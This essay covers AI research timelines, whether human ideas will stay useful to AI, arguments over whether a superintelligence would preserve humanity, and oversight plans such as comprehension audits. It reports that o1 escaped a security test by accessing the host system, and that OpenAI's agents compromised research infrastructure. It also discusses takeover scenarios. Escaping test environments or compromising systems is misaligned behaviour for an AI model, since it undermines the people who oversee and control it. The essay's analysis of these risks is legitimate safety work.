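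A panel of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave much later dates for a different milestone. The table compares the survey with the panel's results, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| | Sacher and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | April and May 2026 |
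| Respondents | 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults | AI experts and superforecasters |
| What AI must do | Make a Nobel-level discovery | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Other conditions | None | It is on sale, it costs at most five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel agrees that it exists |
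| Answer | By 2030, according to 91% of staff and 39% of adults | Median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

One person could consistently give both answers, because an AI might make a single prize-worthy discovery in 2030 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant for another twenty years.

The respondents also differ. Anthropic's staff use the strongest models every day, so they know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a financial interest in rapid progress. The adults came from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of them answered "don't know". The 39% excludes those people, so the share of all adults asked was probably between 31% and 34%. When pollsters repeated the question in late September, shortly after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the figure had risen to 44%.

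The panel's median years assume that the milestone happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would see a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies an overall chance of 60% (0.8 × 0.75). If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

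The panel has been too cautious about AI before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. Within about a year, OpenAI's agents had solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and Levent Alpöge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Early solutions can't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but two so soon are a reason to take the panel's later dates less seriously.

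Neither survey measures the need for human ideas. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by testing a person's hypothesis, or it could take over forming everyday scientific hypotheses without ever making a Nobel-level discovery. AI could also meet the panel's definition while failing at a tenth of a scientist's non-physical tasks, which might include choosing what to study.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a survey by OpenAI employees of scientists who use ChatGPT, gives a better picture of who supplies ideas now. It analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics. The academics often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring a research direction, but when they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so other scientists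 may rely on AI less.

The same study includes a forecast about the speed of discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 250 respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and almost all of them expected AI to make it happen sooner. Their answers don't show whether they thought the idea behind the discovery would come from a person or from AI.

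### OpenAI's timetable

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

OpenAI chose the intern target, defined it and measured its own success. An intern only has to carry out well-defined tasks, so a system could qualify without proposing any hypotheses. The 2028 target is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". Even if OpenAI meets that target on time too, its staff might still be supplying some of the best ideas.

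### How one model forecasts research taste

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, addresses the question more directly because its model includes research taste. In this model, a company's progress depends on how many experiments it can run and how much it gains from each one, which increases with better taste.

The model puts people and AI on a single scale. If a median researcher has a taste of 1, then a researcher *z* standard deviations above the median has a taste of

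T = M^(*z*/3.1),

where M is the taste of someone at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.1 standard deviations up. If M is 4, one of the best researchers in a thousand gets four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.56. For AI, *z* rises by a fixed amount each time *effective compute* grows tenfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software.

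In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, had raised his estimates of M, from 3.7 to 4, and of how fast AI taste improves. He did so because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. Opus 5 had scored close to chance on the test by Baig and colleagues, where the correct answers were researchers' opinions. Its taste may be good where results can settle the question and poor elsewhere, or the researchers' opinions may be unreliable.

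The group's forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

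The forecast uses several methods to estimate when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
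| Recent trend in how much AI speeds up research for each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Recent trend in how much staff think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information from Anthropic, so an error in it could shift several dates at once. Taking everything into account, all the forecasters in the group think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. The group expects this milestone about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects an easier one. Some of the gap may exist because the institute's panel answered before METR published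 its assessment, but most of it must reflect different expectations about AI.

Human ideas could still be useful after AI becomes a superhuman researcher. An AI is superhuman if it does better research alone than people do alone, but human ideas still help if people and AI together would do better than AI alone. A company might prefer its AI to its entire research staff and still do better by keeping a few researchers.

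The single scale for taste also leaves out one way people could help. An AI might choose experiments better than any person but repeatedly overlook the same kind of idea, which a researcher with worse taste overall could supply. A model that ranks both on one scale can show when AI overtakes the best researcher, but not whether that researcher would still have ideas the AI would miss.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates often. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecasts changed little in August, when he still put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, but less than three months later he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The size of these revisions suggests that more surprising evidence could move the date by another year in either direction.

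### Doubts about the 2027 dates

METR's estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers considered much of that evidence open to several interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI agents already do better than on open-ended research.

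Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI may be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guessed. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to let them run more experiments, and those extra experiments may have caused some of the acceleration.

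Tadepalli also doubts reports by Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, even a sevenfold speed-up would be worth as much as having 49 times as many people. This has the strange implication that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI.

By contrast, when OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only

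√(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3.

This comparison probably understates AI's usefulness, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable model. The gain over having no AI must be larger than 1.3, though it could still be far below 7.

Tadepalli's most important objection for human hypotheses in general is that METR studied only AI research. An AI that excels at designing training methods may still lack the data it needs to do well in biology or medicine. Lifland's adjustments in August allowed for data shortages, which he expected to delay AI progress slightly. If Tadepalli is right, human ideas could remain useful in hospital laboratories for years after they stop helping at AI companies.

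Other forecasters remain divided. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many sceptics.

### What happened in chess

In chess, people have already gone from beating computers to having little or nothing to add to their play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage, but both men still made the decisions.

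In 2005, an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later wrote that they won through their skill at directing their programs to examine the right positions in depth. He also wrote that Hydra, a specialized chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

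That advantage shrank as the programs improved. In a similar tournament in 2014, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly. Those totals are weak evidence, because they depend on how many entrants of each kind took part and whom they played. A program playing alone won another such tournament in 2017. The advantage of human help had probably mostly disappeared by then, though no single event marks its end.

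The evidence is weak at both ends of this period. Entrants chose their own hardware and programs, so a winning team may just have had better computers or gained from comparing several programs. A proper test would give the same program the same hardware and thinking time, with and without a human partner, over many games. Nobody appears to have run one large enough for modern chess. Strong programs draw most of their games against each other, which makes a small human contribution very hard to detect. If nine games in ten are draws and a human partner raises the expected score from 50% to 51%, a test would need about 2,000 games for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

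Even so, chess shows that AI can surpass the best humans long before human help stops being useful. People probably continued to improve the play of chess programs for a decade or more after a program first beat the world champion. Science may not follow the same timetable, because chess programs improved fairly slowly in those years compared with recent AI, and chess has fixed rules and a clear result after every game.

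The human partners also contributed more by deciding which positions to analyze further and which program to trust than by inventing moves. The closest skill in science is research taste. If science follows the same pattern, people may keep choosing among AI hypotheses for some time after they stop proposing better ones.

### When a person makes the stronger partner worse

A person who overrules a stronger chess program usually does worse as a result, and researchers have found the same in other tasks. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. As in chess, the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

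Most of the losses came from decision tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a fake review. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, so the analysis provides the least evidence about the tasks most like proposing hypotheses.

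The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before reasoning models or capable agents existed, so they are now useful mainly as history. But in the larger analysis that Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2026, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone. AI has also become better than people at many more tasks since 2023, so if people keep the final say, the combination should do worse than AI alone more often.

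The closest later evidence on research ideas is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which starting from experts' ideas neither helped nor harmed AI agents. The agents could test a bad suggestion and drop it, whereas a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis gets no second attempt. When a laboratory can test several ideas and keep the best, a poor human idea only uses up the experiment needed to test it.

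### An example with twenty experiments

Suppose a laboratory can afford 20 experiments. Each distinct AI idea has a 5% chance of working, and each human idea has a 3% chance. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see when a worse source of ideas is still worth using. If the laboratory tests *a* distinct AI ideas and *h* human ideas, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^*a* × 0.97^*h*.

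The word "distinct" matters because an AI may produce thousands of ideas that are mostly variations on a few, as the system in the first Stanford trial did. Testing the same idea twice adds nothing here. The table shows what happens when the laboratory reserves five of its 20 experiments for human ideas.

| Distinct AI ideas | Chance of success with AI ideas only | With five human ideas |
|---|---|---|
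| 10 | 40% | 49% |
| 15 | 54% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |

With only ten distinct AI ideas, half the experiments would be repeats. Replacing five repeats with human ideas raises the chance of success from 40% to 49%, even though each human idea is less likely to work than an AI idea. With 20 distinct AI ideas, each human idea replaces an AI idea that is more likely to work, and the chance falls from 64% to 60%. The five human ideas are worth about as much as three AI ideas, so with 18 distinct AI ideas the chance of success is the same with or without them.

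A more careful laboratory would use human ideas only in place of repeats. It would gain from them until the AI had 20 distinct ideas, enough to fill the available experiments. It would then stop using human ideas, even though their quality had not changed.

The formula assumes that ideas are *independent*, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others will fail. That is unlikely to be true. An AI's ideas about a disease might all depend on the same theory of its cause, and if that theory is wrong, they will all fail.

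Suppose the AI has 20 distinct ideas that all rely on a theory with a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each idea has a 10% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them works. The average chance per idea is still 5%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 works is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) ≈ 44%,

instead of 64%. If five human ideas don't depend on the theory, using them in place of five AI ideas raises the chance to 48%. The same exchange lowered the chance when all the ideas were independent, so the answer to whether people help has reversed.

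This helps people only if they make different mistakes from the AI. Suppose the human ideas all rely on one theory, and each has a 6% chance of working if the theory is right and none if it is wrong. Their average chance is still 3%, but the exchange lowers the chance of success from 44% to 42%. This could easily happen, because scientists and language models read many of the same papers. Comparing the variety of AI and human ideas, as Bao and colleagues did, therefore answers only part of the question. The value of human ideas also depends on whether they fail for different reasons than AI ideas do, which researchers can find out only by testing both.

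The calculation also counts every success as equally valuable. If human ideas led to larger discoveries when they worked, a laboratory might sensibly accept a lower chance of success. The calculation also omits the cost of employing people, which the value of their ideas would have to cover.

### What could bring the date forward or push it back

Cheaper AI would let a laboratory generate and compare far more ideas for the same money. Human ideas would stop helping sooner if the extra AI ideas were new rather than mostly repeats. Lower prices could also end paid work for people earlier, even if their ideas still helped a little.

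**Training on experimental results** could raise the chance that each AI idea works. In the example with ten distinct AI ideas, doubling that chance from 5% to 10% would give a 65% chance of success without human ideas. Adding five human ideas would raise it to 70%, so the gain from them would fall from about eight percentage points to five. But training might also make the AI's ideas less varied, as it did when Si and colleagues at Stanford tried it, and human ideas would then help more.

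**Slow experiments** can both lengthen and shorten the time that human ideas remain useful. They give AI fewer results to learn from, so its ideas improve more slowly and people can help for longer. But a laboratory that can run fewer experiments also has less reason to use one on a less promising idea. If it can run 20 experiments and its AI has 20 distinct ideas, there is no room for human ones. If it could run 25, adding five human ideas would raise the chance of success from 64% to 69%. Faster and cheaper experiments could therefore make human ideas useful again for a while, until the AI had enough distinct ideas for the extra experiments.

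**Deliberate slowdowns** would delay better AI, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that none will happen. Small ones have already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Astra's share of the computing power in the affected research fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the lost share to other models. Restricting one model may therefore delay AI research much less than it seems to.

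**Unwritten knowledge** could keep human ideas useful longest in fields where experts learn much of what they know by working in a laboratory. A biologist may know that a certain cell line gives misleading results, or that three groups have given up on an approach, although no paper mentions either fact. Even a much more intelligent AI could waste experiments without this knowledge. But the advantage lasts only as long as AI systems lack the knowledge, and a laboratory could give its own AI all its notebooks and failed results.

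## The argument that AI would keep people for their ideas

Some people have argued that a need for human ideas could protect humanity even from a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, whose aims nobody had managed to align. The argument runs as follows:

1. A powerful AI will want knowledge, either for its own sake or because knowledge helps it achieve other aims.
2. People produce ideas or information that it would otherwise miss.
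3. If it destroyed people, it would lose that source for good.
4. It therefore has a reason to preserve people.

Experiments that compare human and AI ideas provide evidence only about whether people have ideas that AI would miss. The argument also depends on the AI's goals, what else could supply the ideas, and how many resources it would take to keep people.

### Four versions

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, starts from a theory of curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data interest an observer only while the observer is learning to *compress* them, which means describing them in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of every falling apple that anyone has recorded. If C(t) is the number of bits the observer needs at time *t*, then the data's interest is the rate at which that number falls:

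I(t) = −dC/dt.

A curious AI would want to study human civilisation because it has patterns still to be learned. The AI would be bored by a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn, and by a screen of random noise, where there is no pattern to find.

Schmidhuber accepts that, by the same theory, an AI will lose interest in people once it understands them. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be fascinated by people "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", and later mostly by one another. In the long run, he expects them to move into space, where there is far more sunlight, and to have little to do with people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares people to ants, which survive in huge numbers although people are smarter. His long-term hope for people therefore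 depends more on AIs being indifferent to them than on AIs needing their ideas. He also acknowledges that people have wiped out many species by accident.

Elon Musk applies a similar idea to xAI, the company he founded to build an AI that tries to understand the universe. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He defended this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that killed everyone would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and would lose "the information associated with humanity", including the chance to see how people develop. He doesn't expect people to control such an AI, and he presents all this as a matter of probabilities.

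Patel objected that an AI could turn people into something more interesting. Musk replied by comparing humanity with a few more identical robots, but Patel pointed out that an AI could build many different kinds of robots.

An advantage of Musk's version is that people could remain worth studying even after AI became better at every kind of research. But being studied can be dangerous. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually turns out badly for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer and compare them with the other half.

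One contributor to LessWrong, an online forum, extended the argument to an AI with almost any aim, even one that only wanted to make paperclips. Such an AI would still benefit from becoming more intelligent, in case it had to compete with a rival from elsewhere in the universe. On this view, it can learn new patterns only from the real world, because a simulation works out the consequences of what it already knows. Human civilisation is the richest known source of such patterns, so the AI should preserve it and interfere as little as possible, to avoid spoiling the data.

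An AI can learn a great deal by working out consequences. Programs have become expert at backgammon and Go by playing against themselves, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without any new measurements of fluids. An AI needs observations to learn facts that can't be calculated, but it could get many of those observations from yeast, stars or the weather.

Ivan Demirev makes a more cautious claim under the name "Mutual Necessity". Demirev conjectures that AI systems that keep improving themselves may gradually lose touch with reality if they have no outside source of novelty, and that free human societies are the only known source rich enough. Demirev proposes tests of this with current models, and does not offer it as a substitute for alignment, which would first have to produce an AI that plans far enough ahead to care about the loss. The argument also fails if an AI can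 find a replacement for people as a source of novelty.

### Whether an AI would want knowledge

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the assumption that AI will have aims of its own. Living things have drives because evolution eliminated those that failed to maintain themselves, whereas a language model produces answers for people and its goals come from their prompts. If Heylighen is right, such an AI would have no motive to destroy people, but it would also lack the curiosity that would give it a reason to protect them.

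However, a system can pursue somebody else's goal in ways that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program to obtain a hidden text. The program failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system running the test and launched a new copy of the program that printed the text. Its training had rewarded it for solving hard problems, so it didn't need an inborn drive to do this.

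Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, so an AI that pursued one would probably seek some. But it would stop when further knowledge was no longer worth the resources needed to get it. Developers would have to train an AI to stay curious about people, and Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. They can reward behaviour that looks curious without finding out what the AI has learned to want. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, for example, might decide that the easiest way is to empty the solar system.

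Even an AI that wanted exactly what Schmidhuber describes might not need people. When Schmidhuber presented his theory at a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI could build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of digits and later reveal the key. Without the key, a million encrypted bits look random and take about a million bits to store. With a 256-bit key and a short program, the AI can reconstruct them all, so it saves almost a million bits at once. Human scientists could hardly supply compression progress that easily.

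### The reply of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the preservation argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI would have no reason to keep people, because it could rearrange their atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that values truth or beauty, and that people find this harder to see because the words sound nicer.

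*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* applies the same reasoning to variety. Even if a superintelligence benefited from diverse advice, it could design AI minds that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

They also consider what would happen if people really were the only source of ideas, using farm animals as a comparison. People need hens because they have no cheaper way to produce eggs. But farms that wanted as many eggs as possible kept hens in terrible conditions because that was cheapest, and farmers bred hens that laid faster. Some modern chickens grow such large breasts that they cannot walk. Farmers also decide which cattle may mate, and companies are trying to make beef without cattle.

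An AI that needed people could likewise confine them, clone the most useful ones and look for something to replace them. Farms treat chickens better when somebody with influence cares about chickens, but wanting eggs doesn't make anyone care. On this view, people would be safe and free only if the AI cared about them for their own sake. Musk pointed out to Patel that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees, but this example supports Yudkowsky and Soares more than it supports him. People protect chimpanzees largely because they care about them, and chimpanzees that were useful to science often ended up in laboratories.

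The comparison with farming is weaker if good ideas depend on freedom, since a frightened scientist may think less well, while a miserable hen still lays eggs. But Patel reminded Musk that scientists made discoveries in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked on bombers as a prisoner. An AI that needed ideas might therefore give some people comfort and time to think without letting them run their own lives, and it would have no such reason to look after everyone else.

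### Whether something else could supply the ideas

An AI could keep using ideas that people had already published, as one did with Elkies's technique for elliptic curves. Under Schmidhuber's theory, a curious system should store everything it has ever observed, so it could keep studying humanity after people were gone. To learn what nobody had written down, an AI could question experts while they were still alive.

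Simulations of people might also supply new ideas. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations of them, perhaps in no more detail than the citizens of a computer game. Nobody knows whether such a crude simulation could come up with the ideas a scientist would. A detailed one might, but building it would require a much better understanding of the brain than anyone has today. Until the simulations worked, the AI would have a reason to keep at least some people.

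The AI could keep a small captive population without new technology, and it might lose little in the quality of the best idea. If everyone has one idea and quality follows a bell curve, the formula for the best of *n* ideas gives an expected best of about 6.4 standard deviations above average for eight billion people and about 4.9 for a million. The AI could therefore keep one person in 8,000 and still get an idea about three-quarters as far above average. It could narrow the gap by choosing the most creative million, or by waiting for them to have more ideas.

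A bell curve may understate the loss from keeping only a million people. If most of the value of science comes from a few extraordinary ideas, eight billion people would have far more of them than a million would. People held captive together might also come to think alike, and their ideas would then tend to fail for the same reasons.

### Whether uncertainty favours keeping people

An AI might not know whether people would ever have another useful idea. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) write that a bottleneck for self-improving AI is identifying in advance which data or tasks will lead to progress. Uncertainty might favour sparing people, because an AI could reverse that decision later but could not reverse extinction.

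Sparing people could take very little of an AI's energy. Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy, the same share as $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. He argues that the AI wouldn't spare people just because it would lose so little, just as a billionaire doesn't spend $77 on something he doesn't want.

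But a possible need for human ideas would give the AI something to want. Suppose it sees a one in a million chance that people will one day have ideas that add 0.1% to everything it can achieve. The expected gain is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹,

which is about twice the cost of the sunlight. So even a very small chance of useful ideas could justify leaving Earth alone if the only alternative were extinction.

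The calculation changes if people are also a danger to the AI. If there were a one in a million chance that free people would build a rival that took 1% of the AI's resources, the AI's expected loss would be 10⁻⁸ of its resources, ten times the expected gain from people's ideas.

The AI could also keep people as a possible source of ideas using much less energy than Earth receives from the sun. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping everyone's bodies running would take 800 billion watts, at 100 watts each. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food would take more. A million captive people would need only 100 million watts. People similarly store old crop varieties as frozen seeds, instead of planting fields of every variety, in case the genes turn out to be useful.

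### Trade with a much stronger partner

Some people expect comparative advantage to protect humanity through trade, even if AI becomes better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* tests this idea with an example in which a person and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos.

| Energy needed for | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| One cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |

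The AI is far better than the person at making both hamburgers and videos, but a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers and takes the person only as much as one. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would still gain from the trade if the AI became a thousand times more efficient at making hamburgers and videos.

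The AI would gain much more by taking the person's energy than by trading. It could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one. If the person makes 100 videos a day, theft would bring the AI a million joules a day, compared with the 1,000 it saves through trade. If the AI would lose only the trade when a theft failed, it would do better to attempt the theft whenever its chance of success was above one in 1,000. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* puts the threshold at one in 50,000, but that seems to leave out the gains from trade that the AI would risk.

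In general, let S be the energy that trade saves the AI and E the energy that people use. Trade benefits the AI whenever S is above zero, but an AI strong enough to take the energy does better to leave it with people only if

S > E.

In the example, S is 1,000 joules and E is a million.

For humanity as a whole, E could be enormous. The sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 21 million watts per person. If the AI could turn all of it into electricity, each person's share would run about 20,000 AI chips at a kilowatt each. Human ideas would have to be worth more than anything the AI could achieve with those chips. An idea might be worth that much if the AI could never have had it alone, but probably not if the AI would have found it a little later. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only if the AI would find their ideas extremely hard to replace, which anyone making the preservation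 argument has to show.

Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. They could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that horses never traded with their owners. David Ricardo's theory of trade compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse a bad deal. A conqueror can ignore refusals and take the land, the labour or both. Restrepo's finding that wages stay above zero likewise depends on people being free to sell their work and keep the pay.

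### The debate about trading with ants

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't explain jobs to them or make agreements with them, whereas an AI could talk to people. Grace is answering a comparison sometimes made by people who doubt that an AI would trade with humanity. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, checking inside walls for smoke and keeping pests off crops, and people can't get most of it by force. Grace guesses that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, less than a human cleaner would cost.

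Grace accepts that AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people can do. But it might become very powerful before then, and people could remain useful for various small jobs in the meantime.

In a reply to Grace, Yudkowsky argued that trade requires more than communication. For people to trade with ants, the ants would also have to keep their agreements and do the work reliably, and people would have to lack any technology that could do the job with fewer resources, such as genetically engineered ants that ate less. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have such a technology for anything a person can do. If he is right, it would have no reason to trade with people, even though they could talk to it.

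The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that people can communicate with dogs and still own them. People bred wolves into animals that obey, rather than offering them better terms. Beekeepers also control how bees breed, take their honey and replace it with cheap syrup. Being useful to people has not given bees any say in how people treat them.

Communication can also help the stronger side make threats. One reader imagined ants that offered to leave a house for $1, because poisoning them would cost the owner $20. Another noted that if the ants believed the threat of poison, the owner could make them leave without paying. Threats should work less well for getting ideas, because an AI may not be able to tell whether a scientist is withholding one, whereas the owner can see whether the ants have left. The scientist would then have some bargaining power, but only until the AI learned to read minds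 or found the idea elsewhere.

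## Safety plans that depend on people supplying ideas

Today's AI systems still rely on people for ideas, and some safety plans use that reliance while it lasts, since a superintelligence might have little reason to keep people for their ideas. The need for human ideas could slow AI research enough for people to oversee it, and could give them influence over companies and governments. It could also leave people in charge of the concepts behind alignment research while AI does most of the work.

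### Human ideas as a speed limit

In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between AI scientists, issued a statement that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only with "explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). A person can approve many changes quickly without understanding any of them. But if AI research needs human assistance, such as ideas that AI can't produce, it can't get far ahead of the people who assist it.

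Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, including *h* days spent on ideas that AI can't supply. If AI does everything else *s* times as fast, the project takes

*h* + (100 − *h*)/*s*

days. The table shows what happens if AI is 100 times as fast.

| Days of human ideas | Length of project in days | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
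| 5 | 6.0 | 17 times |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50 times |
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 times |

The limit weakens long before AI stops needing people, because halving the human part of the work nearly doubles the speed. Replacing the last day of human work then doubles it again.

Slow progress makes oversight possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since researchers would have more time to check results and AI agents leave more detailed records than people do. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and companies may employ fewer people who know their systems in detail. Governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

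At AI companies, people's share of the work is shrinking. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development by August 2026. In that work, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Anthropic also predicts that human review will slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote of "barely" looking at raw code any more.

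Human review slows research less reliably than a dependence on human ideas, because a company can carry on without review when it runs out of reviewers but has to wait when it runs out of ideas. Once AI can supply the ideas, people slow research down only if the company chooses to let them.

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to commit to that choice in advance. In their *comprehension audits*, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. They have to explain, without help from AI, its design and how it works. No single person has to understand everything, and nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it until the team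 has corrected the failure. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything.

This would tie the pace of research to human understanding rather than human ideas, so it could still work after AI had better ideas than anyone. It would stop working when AI research became too hard for experts to follow, or when a company dropped the audits. People may also lose the necessary skills sooner than expected. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well and, on average, saved little time.

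People might keep the work of choosing research questions for longer than the rest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, divides setting research directions into checking results and choosing what is worth checking. AI systems have improved themselves most where a strong automatic check exists, such as a proof checker, but no such check can determine which question a laboratory should ask.

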